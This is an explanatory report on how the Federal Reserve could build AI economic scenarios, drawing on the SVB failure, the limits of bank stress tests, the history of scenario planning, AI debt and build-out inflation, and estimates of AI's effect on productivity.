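In the 2026 test, falling interest rates offset some of the banks' losses. When yields fall, older bonds with higher interest payments become more valuable, which accounts for most of the roughly $43 billion that the largest banks gain in the scenario. Rising rates make older bonds less valuable. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year government bond with 1.5% interest. If new bonds then pay 4%, the bank can sell the old one for only about $80.

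Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, had this problem. Its deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term bonds while interest rates were close to their lowest. From March 2022 to February 2023, the FOMC raised the federal funds rate by 4.5 percentage points. By the end of 2022, the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, almost as much as its entire capital of about $16 billion.

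On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling other bonds and that it needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. They had good reason to withdraw quickly because about 94% of the bank's deposits were above the federal insurance limit.

The severe scenarios in the Fed's main bank stress test left out rising interest rates, the risk that sank SVB. In the years before the bank failed, short-term rates in those scenarios either fell to almost zero or stayed there, including in the 2023 scenario, which the Board published a month before the collapse. That assumption makes sense for a deep recession, because the Fed would cut rates in one, but by 2023 the Fed was raising rates faster than it had for decades.

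The staff had not always overlooked this. In the mid-2010s they also ran a milder "adverse" scenario, which in some years combined a weak economy with rising rates. Congress stopped requiring the adverse scenario in 2018.

SVB never took the Fed's stress test, so it goes too far to say that a rising-rate scenario would have saved it. The 2018 law raised the threshold for mandatory annual testing from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Fed chose to test banks between $100 billion and $250 billion every two years, and it gave newcomers time to prepare. SVB had about $210 billion in assets when it failed, and its first test would have been in 2024.

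Even if SVB had taken a test with rising rates, its capital might have looked healthy. Banks can record bonds at cost if they plan to hold them to maturity, so a fall in market value doesn't reduce their capital. When calculating its capital, SVB could also leave out losses on bonds it might sell, an exemption the largest banks don't have. The loss became unavoidable only when customers wanted their money back, and the test measures capital rather than whether a bank can survive a run.

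SVB's managers and supervisors had other warnings. The Fed's review of the failure, which Barr led and the Fed published in April 2023, found that the bank had failed its internal tests of whether it could meet withdrawals, and that its managers had responded partly by switching to less cautious assumptions. Supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it collapsed, about three times the usual number for a similar bank. A better scenario would have helped only if someone had been required to act on the result.

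In 2024 the Fed ran an exploratory exercise in which rates rose and banks had to pay much more to keep deposits, but it did not use the results to set capital requirements. In the main scenarios for 2025 and 2026, both short-term and long-term yields still fall. The 2026 test still counts gains and losses on saleable bonds only for the largest banks and for others that choose to include them.

### Proposals for AI stress tests

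In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons called for AI-specific stress tests and said that regulators were taking a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reported that the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems. Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026) noted that neither regulator was running an AI-specific test of markets or of cyber defences.

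The committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA on 16 April, as reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In the Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), its deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" charge and agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable for understanding AI. The Bank is adding AI scenarios to tests it already runs, including exercises that cover the whole financial system and tests of firms' cyber defences, but Breeden did not announce a separate AI test.

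The Bank's plans cover the danger that AI trading programs might react to bad news in the same way and all sell at once, which it is studying through simulations with foreign counterparts. They also cover AI-assisted cyberattacks. A taskforce that the Bank supports has published two scenarios of such attacks for firms to use in their own tests.

The third is a sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets. Breeden wrote that technology companies had mostly paid for AI infrastructure from profits and share sales, but that their borrowing was growing quickly, some of it from private lenders outside the banking system. The fall might also spread beyond the AI industry. Earlier in 2026, investors sold shares in software companies that AI might put out of business, and some private lenders had lent heavily to those companies.

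This work is the closest foreign counterpart to Warsh's exercise. Bank staff are also studying how AI could affect the wider economy, but they are looking for threats to the financial system, while Warsh's staff have to help a committee set interest rates. The Bank also says it is examining the "range and distribution" of outcomes, which suggests that it wants some idea of how likely they are, whereas Warsh gave no probabilities.

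The American stress test already covers much of what would happen in an AI crash. Its 2026 scenario includes a 58% fall in share prices, a jump in companies' borrowing costs and large losses on business loans. A bank with enough capital for that combination could probably absorb a bad year for AI shares. The test might still miss concentrated risks, such as several banks lending to the same few data-centre developers.

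The displacement scenario fits the existing test much less well. Warsh, quoted in Inquisitr, described an expansion that "could bring substantial labor market disruption", with growth still above its long-run average. In the bank test, unemployment rises because output collapses, and interest rates fall almost to zero. If AI put many people out of work during a boom, they would still miss credit card payments, but the Fed might have little reason to cut rates. Banks would have many of the same losses without the bond gains that come from falling rates. The Fed could check this by running its test with high unemployment, strong growth and steady interest rates.

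### Where scenario planning came from

Companies usually write scenarios to make their own decisions rather than to satisfy a regulator. The practice grew out of military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, was studying nuclear war. He had no record of past nuclear wars from which to calculate odds, so he wrote out, step by step, how one might start and escalate, to find the points where somebody would have to make a choice.

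Kahn later applied the method to society and the economy. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener set a "surprise-free" projection beside several variations, much as the Fed sets its baseline beside alternatives. The earliest scenarios in the Fed's records date from 1968.

The oil company Shell made scenarios famous in business. Pierre Wack, who led much of the work at its London headquarters, described it in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985. Shell's first scenarios only combined different outcomes for things everybody already knew were uncertain. Managers found them reasonable but did not know how to use them.

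Wack's team then asked what the oil-producing countries would want. Some of them, such as Saudi Arabia, were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep pumping more oil at a low price. Rich countries were planning as if they would keep doing so. In 1972 the team showed Shell's directors a scenario in which supply tightened and prices jumped. Arab producers cut supply in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. By Wack's account, managers who had thought about the possibility cut back their investment plans sooner than competitors.

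The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests because it is one success, told mainly by people who took part. Others also saw trouble ahead, including James Akins, an American diplomat who published a warning about oil supplies in April 1973. Shell also made poor decisions with the same scenarios available. Around the time of the embargo, it bought into a nuclear reactor business and lost heavily.

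Wack's complaint about the early scenarios still applies to the three that Warsh described. Most people, if asked how AI might turn out, would also list a boom, job losses and a crash. To make these scenarios useful in Wack's sense, the staff would have to explain who would do what and why, for example which lenders would cut back first in a crash.

### Limits and plans on trading desks

Trading firms use scenarios on a much shorter timescale. Their risk managers apply the price changes from a past crisis to the firm's current holdings. Suppose a fund has $100 million in a broad mix of US shares and $100 million in ten-year Treasury bonds. In 2008 shares lost about 37%, including dividends, while the bonds gained about 20%, so a repeat would cost the fund about $17 million. In 2022 both lost about 18%, so a repeat would cost about $36 million. The second loss is about twice the first, although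 shares fell only half as far, because the bonds would add to the fund's losses instead of offsetting them.

Past crises don't include every shock that could happen, so risk managers also invent some. The Fed does the same for banks with large trading businesses. In the 2026 test, ten banks had $37 billion in hypothetical losses from trading and the failure of a major trading partner. Under the new rules, each of these banks will face two invented market shocks a year, and the Fed will count whichever produces the larger loss.

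Using the worse result to set capital requirements works because too much capital usually does less harm than too little. The FOMC can't choose an interest rate that way, because a rate that is safe in a boom may be much too high in a slump.

A replayed crisis is useful for a contingency plan when the firm sets a loss limit and decides what to do if the replay exceeds it. If the imaginary fund had decided never to risk losing more than $25 million in any of its scenarios, the 2022 replay would exceed the limit, and its managers would have to sell almost a third of both holdings or buy protection against a fall. Many firms also set position limits, which cap how much of one asset a trader can own regardless of the scenario results. Firms set these rules in calm periods because traders who are losing money can usually find a reason to delay acting.

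Other companies plan for events such as a factory fire or the loss of a major supplier. A good plan specifies what triggers it, who is in charge and what that person may do without asking permission. Banks must have a plan for raising cash in an emergency. SVB had one, but it did not test in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Fed's emergency lending facility, and it was not ready to do so quickly when its customers rushed to withdraw their money.

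Plans can also make a crisis worse if many firms have the same one. In the 1980s, pension funds and other large investors used "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling more share futures as the market fell. On 19 October 1987, many of them tried to sell at once, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force blamed the strategy for part of the fall. The Fed would face a greater difficulty, because investors would start trading on any plan it announced long before it had to act.

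The bank war rooms of January 2025 were looser than this. The banks knew roughly which announcements to expect from Trump and wanted to understand each one quickly. Pringle mentions no thresholds or actions set in advance. In that respect, a war room is closer than a trading limit to Warsh's exercise, which also produces analysis without committing anyone to a decision.

### A Fed threshold, and how the methods compare

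In December 2012 the FOMC announced something close to a contingency plan. It said it would keep interest rates near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided it did not expect inflation above 2.5% and longer-term inflation expectations stayed stable. Ben Bernanke, then the chair, stressed that reaching 6.5% would not automatically lead to a rate increase. Unemployment fell faster than the committee had expected, partly because people left the labour force. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, the committee dropped the 6.5% threshold. It did not raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

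The announcement achieved its main purpose, which was to tell investors that rates would stay low for a long time. But it did not last as a guide to when rates should rise, because the unemployment rate alone was a poor summary of the labour market. An unemployment threshold would be even harder to use in the displacement scenario, where lower interest rates might not help many of the people who had lost their jobs.

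Warsh has not announced any threshold for AI. To set one, the committee would need indicators that distinguish the scenarios early enough to act on. It would then have to decide whether crossing the threshold should change the interest rate or only require a new discussion. Requiring a discussion would be easier for members to accept, and it would still stop them from ignoring a warning as SVB's managers did.

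| | Fed bank stress test | Company or trading-desk contingency plan | Warsh's AI scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Set capital requirements for large banks | Limit losses and save time in a crisis | Explore how AI could affect growth and jobs |
| Severity | Severe recession, with published figures | Anything from a bad week to a threat to the firm's survival | One good outcome and two worse ones, with no published figures |
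| Probabilities | None | Often none | None |
| Who acts | The bank, under Fed supervision | A manager or trader whom the plan names | The FOMC could, but has announced no plan to |
| What result triggers action | Projected losses set the buffer; a bank that falls below its requirement must restrict payouts (the 2026 results do not change buffers) | A loss, price or event crosses a limit set beforehand | None announced |

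## Choosing which AI scenarios to model

A bank stress test needs only one severe recession, but the FOMC needs several scenarios, and it could easily overlook a danger that none of them includes. Staff can narrow the many open questions about AI by asking which answers would change the interest rate the committee sets over the next few years. The committee could set a very different rate if it knew whether AI will put two million people out of work, but learning whether AI can diagnose cancer would hardly change the rate, even though the answer matters enormously to patients.

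### Combining the main uncertainties

According to The Korea Daily's *AI economic impact* (2026), Warsh's scenarios differ in how much AI raises productivity, whether workers share the gains through jobs and incomes, and whether the returns justify the investment. Even with two possible outcomes for each, there are eight combinations. Warsh did not say how investors fare under displacement, and the table assumes they do well.

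| Large rise in productivity? | Do workers gain? | Does the investment pay off? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Shared boom |
| Yes | No | Yes | Displacement |
| Yes | Yes | No | Cheap AI: customers and workers gain, investors lose |
| Yes | No | No | Job losses and a crash together |
| No | No | Yes | AI replaces workers without adding much output |
| No | No | No | Disappointment |
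| No | Yes | No | Workers gain only while construction lasts, then disappointment |
| No | Yes | Yes | Inconsistent: too little extra output to reward both |

The last row can be left out, and the row above it also leads to disappointment, but more slowly. That leaves three combinations that Warsh did not describe.

The Cheap AI scenario has the best historical support. US share prices roughly halved between March 2000 and October 2002, and telecom companies went bankrupt with much of their new fibre-optic cable unused. But output per hour grew by more than 3% a year on average from 2001 to 2004, partly because other businesses were learning to use the technology. In Warsh's third scenario, the productivity gains never arrive, whereas they did after the last big technology bust. The FOMC would have trouble telling the two scenarios apart in the first months of a crash.

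AI could replace workers without adding much output. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call machines that are only slightly cheaper than the people they replace "so-so" technologies. At a self-checkout till, the shop saves a cashier's wage and the customer does the scanning, so total output barely rises. AI companies could make good money selling software like this. Unemployment would rise without the fast growth of the displacement scenario, and the result would look much like an ordinary slump.

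A combination can also be internally consistent but require an implausible timetable. Economists at Warsh's conference said that firms, rather than the technology, determine how fast AI spreads, and that its use so far is "wide but shallow", according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). If the staff assume a jump in national productivity in 2027, they should explain why so many firms would have reorganised their work so quickly.

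The same economists raised the possibility of a "China shock" for white-collar workers. The original China shock was the loss of US factory jobs to Chinese imports after 2000. The losses were heavy in particular towns, many of which never fully recovered, but national unemployment still fell to 4.4% in late 2006. If AI displaces workers in the same way, the damage could be severe for the people affected but hardly visible in the unemployment rate that Warsh used to define the scenario.

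Modelling every combination would give the committee more scenarios than it could use. Staff can merge scenarios that call for roughly the same interest rate. For example, they could treat job losses together with a crash as a severe version of the disappointment scenario, and cheap AI as a version with a stronger recovery.

### The evidence for the disappointment scenario

On 13 November 2026, three days before Warsh spoke, the Fed published its twice-yearly Financial Stability Report. It includes a New York Fed survey from September and October of 23 contacts at banks, securities firms and investment funds. Of these contacts, 87% cited AI as a main risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses Biggest Threat To Financial System And Wider Global Economy* (2026). The figure was 30% in November 2025, according to WICPA's *Fed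 survey* (2025).

In the Fed's survey, 20 of the 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a prominent risk to financial stability, but not all of them had a crash in mind. 信報's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* lists several worries, including cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI profits that sets off a wider fall in markets. Only 12 respondents (52%) cited a broad fall in risky assets. Respondents also did not necessarily think the risks they named were likely. Still, the increase in a year is too large to dismiss, and the survey came before the latest turmoil in the shares of the chip designer Nvidia.

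Borrowing figures are better evidence because they measure what companies have done. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt that year to pay for advanced computing, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026). Its share of investment-grade bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from less than 6% to about 31%. Publicly traded debt of this kind now totals more than $1.1 trillion, and nobody knows exactly how much private lenders have added. The commitments may exceed $3 trillion when guarantees and leases that have not yet started are included, 信報 reports. The Fed compares the boom with telecom investment in the late 1990s and expects spending to overtake it soon.

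Some AI financing is circular. A chip designer buys a stake in a small data-centre company, which borrows to buy the designer's chips and offers them as collateral. To reassure the lender, the chip designer may guarantee the chips' resale value, and a large cloud company may sign a long lease on the building. If demand for AI falls, the chips lose value and the designer has to pay out on its guarantee just when it is selling fewer new chips. The Fed warns that the big companies could therefore lose much more than the debts on their balance sheets suggest. But it adds that they might be able to absorb the losses, which would protect the rest of the financial system.

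FOMC participants have become more worried too. In December 2025, a Fed official told them that large technology companies were relying more on debt to pay for AI (Federal Reserve minutes). A month later, only "a few" participants said that opaque private financing of AI needed watching (minutes reprinted by TrendMacro, 2026). By October 2026, most participants noted that AI debt was growing quickly and that much of it came through complex, opaque arrangements, and almost all discussed the risk that returns would disappoint (中财网, *美联储纪要鹰声大作*, 2026).

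This shows that more people would lose money if AI investment disappointed, not that it will disappoint. *比加息更关键的纪要细节* (东方财富网, 2026) reports that the same minutes identify high asset prices and hedge funds' borrowing as the most prominent weaknesses in the financial system, and the finances of banks and households as important protection. A good scenario in which AI investment disappoints would therefore include losses for hedge funds as well as for lenders and shareholders, but need not assume a banking crisis like that of 2008.

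In November 2025, market contacts said that a change in sentiment about AI could cause large losses in public and private markets. If big enough, these losses could weaken the labour market and make borrowing harder (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). Staff could build the scenario from those steps and estimate the size of each.

### Inflation from the data-centre boom

The main gap in Warsh's three scenarios is inflation from data-centre construction. Rugaber observed for the Associated Press that Warsh did not mention it in San Francisco. The week before, several other policymakers had argued that this construction was worsening inflation by sharply raising demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. This demand comes before most of the productivity gains that might eventually lower prices.

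The clearest case is memory chips, whose manufacturers have not kept up with orders from data centres. Data centres compete with phone and computer makers for the same supply. US smartphone prices rose in October 2026 at the fastest pace on record, though the separate price series for smartphones is only a few years old. Official statisticians treat improvements in quality as price cuts, so the index normally falls. This makes a record rise more striking than it would be for a product such as eggs.

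The evidence on whether data centres raise electricity bills is mixed. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. The price for most of its area rose from about $29 per megawatt a day to $270 in the auction of July 2024. PJM's independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total. But in a study of 2019 to 2024, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found that electricity prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Data centres seem to raise bills mainly where they are built faster than new power plants.

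These price rises alone would not create a serious inflation problem. Phones and computers make up less than 1% of the consumer price index, and electricity about 2.5%. A 20% rise in the prices of phones and computers would add less than 0.2 percentage points to inflation, and a 10% rise in electricity prices about 0.25 points. The build-out could keep inflation far above 2% only if the price pressure spread to other goods and services.

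At the October meeting, several participants thought the effects of the investment boom were already spreading beyond the industries that supply data centres, according to 中财网. Some added that if suppliers expanded more slowly than expected, the boom could push demand ahead of supply across the economy. Wholesale inflation has reached a four-year high of 6.5%, according to a headline linked from International Business Times' *Fed Officials Consider Bigger December Rate Hike* (2026). Participants also blamed tariffs and energy for high inflation.

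The staff may have good reason to leave build-out inflation out of the AI scenarios, because it is already happening and belongs in the baseline. Most participants expected inflation to stay high in the near term and then fall as the effects of tariffs, energy and the build-out faded. But the staff still need a scenario in which those effects don't fade. Policymakers already disagreed about this at Warsh's first meeting as chair in June. One group expected continuing price pressure from AI, while another expected falling energy prices to bring inflation down, as reported in Axios' *Fed saw "upside risks" to inflation, disagreed on rate path* (2026).

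A build-out inflation scenario could assume that technology companies keep spending heavily through 2028, that chip factories and power plants open late, and that higher costs spread to wages and other prices. Staff would also have to decide how AI investment responds to interest rates. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, describes a boom that the Fed "can't cool" and expects ordinary borrowers to pay for the attempt. According to The Korea Daily, higher rates could reduce investment by making AI companies' debt more expensive. Lichtenberg's view fits companies that pay for data centres out of profits, but is less convincing the more they borrow.

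Politics could also stop data centre construction. Lichtenberg reports that voters rejected data centres in the November midterm elections. If local opposition blocked many projects, demand for copper and electricity would ease, but computing power might become scarce and AI services more expensive. The effect on growth could resemble that of disappointment with AI, even if people still had faith in the technology.

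Unlike the cases in the table, build-out inflation is more a phase than a final outcome. It could come first and then turn into a shared boom, displacement or a crash. The order matters to the FOMC because a crash that begins with, for example, interest rates at 5% and inflation at 4% is a different problem from one that begins with inflation at 2%.

### An attack on infrastructure

Warsh raised AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure as a risk outside the three scenarios. In the September and October survey, 43% of the Fed's market contacts explicitly cited cyberattacks. The week of Warsh's speech, Fortune reported that four major American systems had broken in six days and that flawed software patches had disrupted banks and airlines.

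New York Fed economists have already modelled a cyberattack on a large bank. In *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee assumed that one of the five most active banks could receive payments for a day but not send any. Money piled up at that bank and other banks ran short. On average, banks holding 38% of the system's assets, excluding the attacked bank, were significantly affected. The scenario is useful because it starts from a specific failure and traces how it disrupts payments between banks, whereas "a major cyberattack" could mean almost anything.

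An infrastructure attack differs from Warsh's three scenarios, which unfold over years and would be met mainly with changes in interest rates. An attack could do most of its damage in days, and the Fed would first have to lend to banks and keep payments moving. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it lent banks about $45 billion in one day through its emergency facility, which normally lends well under $1 billion. It cut interest rates by half a point five days later. An infrastructure attack therefore belongs mainly in a contingency plan, and staff should add it to the interest-rate scenarios only if they expect the economic damage to last.

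### Growth far beyond historical experience

Warsh has often said that growth could rise considerably. Fox Business' *Warsh says Fed's main focus should be on prices* reports that in August he said the potential for "substantially higher growth" was increasing. He also compared AI's progress to a faster version of Moore's law, the regular doubling in the number of components on a chip. In San Francisco he described growth "substantially higher than the long-run average", but did not say how much higher.

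An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, at 4% in 18 years, and at 10% in about seven. Charles Jones, one of the leaders of Warsh's productivity task force, used 10% growth as an example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a paper on whether faster growth would be worth a risk of human extinction. Growth could reach such rates if AI did research that led to better AI, which then did more research. He, Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones also examined the main counterargument, which is that essential tasks that are hard to automate can hold back the whole economy however fast other tasks improve.

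For the next few rate decisions, a scenario with 10% growth is probably less useful than one with 3.5%. Building power stations and reorganising companies takes time, and the staff's models are based on decades in which growth never stayed near 10%. But the 10% scenario can matter before the growth arrives. If investors began to expect such growth, they would try to borrow and spend now against much higher future incomes, and long-term interest rates could jump within weeks. Staff could examine that change in expectations without modelling the whole transformation.

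For regular use, then, a reasonable set would be Warsh's three scenarios plus build-out inflation, with the attack and extreme growth as separate exercises.

### How other institutions have chosen

Michael Barr, the Fed governor who voted against the stress-test rules, was using AI scenarios before Warsh became chair. In speeches in February and May 2025, he contrasted two scenarios, one of incremental change, in which AI mostly helps people do their existing work better, and one in which AI transforms the economy. By February 2026 he had three scenarios, including one in which AI development stalls.

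In June 2025, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas set out a much wider range of scenarios. They started from the long-run growth of US output per person and added a modest boost from AI. They also included two versions of a "singularity", in which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Output per person soars in one version and falls to zero in the other because humanity dies out. They saw little evidence for giving either version much weight.

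The International Monetary Fund published an upside and a downside case for AI in January 2026. Its baseline was global growth of 3.3% that year.

| | Scenarios | Main figures |
|---|---|---|
| Barr, 2025 | Incremental change; transformation | No growth figures |
| Barr, February 2026 | Gradual adoption; boom with mass job losses; stalled AI | No growth figures |
| Dallas Fed, June 2025 | Trend; AI boost; benign singularity; extinction | Output per person grows 1.9% a year on trend, 2.1% for ten years with the boost |
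| IMF, January 2026 | Faster AI adoption | Up to 0.3 points more global growth in 2026, then 0.1 to 0.8 points more a year |
| IMF, January 2026 | Moderate fall in AI share prices, with tighter credit | 0.4 points less global growth |
| Warsh, November 2026 | Shared boom; displacement; disappointment | None |

The Dallas Fed's modest boost would leave output per person only about 2% higher after ten years. Warsh's two high-growth scenarios probably fall in the huge gap between that and the singularity. The top of the IMF's range, 0.8 percentage points a year, would add about 4% to output in five years, which is closer to the persistent acceleration Warsh described. But the IMF's figures are for the world, and the US effect could be larger because much of the investment is there.

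Warsh's set has no counterpart to Barr's gradual adoption scenario. The Fed's baseline may already assume something similar, but outsiders can't tell how unusual the shared boom scenario is meant to be unless they know what the baseline assumes. None of these sets includes a separate scenario for inflation from the AI build-out.

### Common mistakes

Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, warned against sets of three scenarios in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) because people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Warsh's three scenarios could be misread this way. Unemployment is lowest in the shared boom, higher under displacement and highest after disappointment, so displacement can look like a sensible compromise, though nothing Warsh said suggests that it is the most likely. Adding a fourth scenario, or showing the baseline next to the other three, would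 remove the obvious middle.

It is also easy to write scenarios that differ only in degree. The Philadelphia speech of March 2026 used high, medium and low productivity growth, which can show how sensitive the interest rate is to productivity growth but not what happens if productivity rises while employment falls. A difference in degree is worth a separate scenario when it changes how events unfold. For example, lenders might survive a 20% fall in AI share prices without much trouble, while a 50% fall could force some of them to stop lending.

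Leaving out a politically awkward scenario is the hardest mistake to correct from inside an institution. In 2011 European regulators left a Greek government default out of their bank stress tests because European leaders insisted it would not happen. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia, which held a lot of southern European government debt, passed in July but needed a rescue in October, and Greece defaulted the following March.

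The build-out inflation scenario could be awkward for Warsh's Fed because it would link AI to higher interest rates, while the Trump administration promotes AI and has pressed for lower rates. According to The Korea Daily, Warsh told the San Francisco conference that the Fed was neither for nor against AI but could not be completely neutral about American leadership. Harris expects no challenge from the productivity task force either, because "we already know their conclusion".

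This is a reason for suspicion, but it is far from proof. Mass job losses and a stock market crash are also awkward for an administration that promotes AI, and Warsh described both in public. Inflation from the AI build-out is also discussed openly in the FOMC's minutes. Letting policymakers outside the Board nominate scenarios would be a simple safeguard. Logan, Hammack and Kashkari, the regional presidents who wanted tighter policy in July, would be obvious people to ask for a scenario about inflation.

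## Turning each scenario into numbers

To work out an interest rate for a scenario, the FOMC would need at least four numbers: inflation, unemployment, the natural rate of unemployment (u*) and the neutral interest rate (r*). Economists usually start by estimating AI's direct effect on productivity, jobs or share prices, then use a model of the whole economy to estimate the rest.

### How much AI adds to productivity

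Most estimates start from a result about total factor productivity (TFP), which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 that when part of the economy finds a cheaper way to do its work, TFP rises by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For example, if work that accounts for 2% of GDP becomes 25% cheaper, TFP rises by about 0.5%.

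Daron Acemoglu applied this rule to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI could do tasks that make up 20% of GDP, that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years, and that it would cut the labour cost of each by 27%. Labour is 53.5% of the cost of this kind of work. Multiplying these together (0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535) gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, which is too small to notice in the national statistics.

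Two of these inputs now look out of date. The 27% saving comes from experiments with the AI tools of 2022 and 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision (software that interprets images). Companies often had to pay for a custom-built computer vision system, but they can start using a language model for the price of a subscription.

Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's 2024 inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel from the same year, and with three scenarios for 2030 from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026).

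| | Share of work AI could affect | Share of that work AI takes on | Cost saving | Labour's share | Total TFP gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years | 0.07 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years | 0.68 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 30% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years | 0.12 |
| Same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 45% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years | 0.51 |
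| Same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years | 2.10 |

The savings in the last three rows are in logarithmic units, which make large cuts look bigger than they are. For example, the 80% in the extreme scenario means costs fall by about 55%.

Aghion and Bunel's result is ten times Acemoglu's. None of their inputs is more than three times as large as his, but the inputs are multiplied together, so the differences compound.

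Some of the disagreement is about how to read the same data. Acemoglu estimated the share of work AI could affect using a study that sorted tasks into five bands by how much of each task AI could do. He counted only tasks in the top band, where AI could do at least 90% of the work. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, also counted the 50–90% band, which raised the affected share of the economy from 20% to 40%. Arnon kept the 23% figure for profitable uses and assumed savings of 25%, rising to 40% over the coming decades. Under these assumptions, TFP is 1.5% higher by 2035.

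At the other extreme, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a gain of about 20% over ten years by multiplying 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and a labour share of 57%. This is probably too high. The calculation assumes that companies adopt AI for every task it can do, whether or not that is profitable. It also treats a productivity gain as a cost saving. A worker who becomes 175% more productive needs 36% of the time to do the same job, a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead of 175.1%, the estimate would be about 7%, close to Aghion and Bunel's.

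Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, expects something similar. In July 2026 he said he thought annual growth in labour productivity (output per hour) could rise from 1.5% to about 2.5%, but not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for (reported in 冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Labour productivity eventually rises by more than TFP because companies also buy more equipment. If labour receives 60% of income, an extra point of labour productivity growth corresponds to about 0.6 points of TFP growth. That is between the substantial scenario and Aghion and Bunel's estimate, so an extra percentage point of growth a year is a reasonable first guess for the shared boom.

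### When AI speeds up research

The formula gives a total gain, but an economic model needs a value for every quarter. Arnon spreads the gain over time, using the adoption of earlier technologies such as the internet and cloud computing as a guide. AI adds 0.09 points to TFP growth in 2027 and 0.2 points at its peak in 2032. After that, companies start to run out of profitable new uses, and the boost fades to less than 0.04 points.

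This kind of path can't produce the persistently faster growth of Warsh's shared boom. The staff would need a model of how AI speeds up research to produce that growth.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses such a model. Jones co-leads Warsh's productivity task force. In the model, the growth rate of the stock of ideas equals a constant times research effort divided by the cube of the stock. Ideas therefore get harder to find as the stock grows, and research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep the stock growing by 1% a year.

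Suppose that AI suddenly doubled research effort, which then went back to growing by 3% a year. The stock of ideas would at first grow by 2% a year instead of 1%. But as ideas became harder to find, half of the extra growth would be gone after about 14 years, and the stock would end up 26% larger than without the doubling. Growth would not stay higher forever, but a committee that looks two or three years ahead can treat the increase as permanent.

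Growth can keep accelerating if the new ideas also lead to better machines, which then take over more of the work, including research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. Essential tasks that AI can't speed up, which they call "weak links", slow the flywheel down. Even if AI could draft any legal document instantly, a company would still have to wait for a judge to hear its case.

The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for too little of another. If AI did a set of tasks with unlimited productivity, and those tasks accounted for a share *s* of GDP, output would be multiplied by

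(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP. With σ at 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain less than 1%. Work that people could do remotely on a computer is about a third of GDP. If all of it were unlimited and free, GDP would rise by less than 20% with σ at 0.3 and by 50% with σ at 0.5, and it would more than triple with σ at 0.75. The staff would have to choose a value of σ from past data, but AI might change σ by making it easier to reorganise work around the slow tasks.

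Jones and Tonetti run the full model in two ways. If machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual trend, so it is better as an upper limit than as a path for the next few years.

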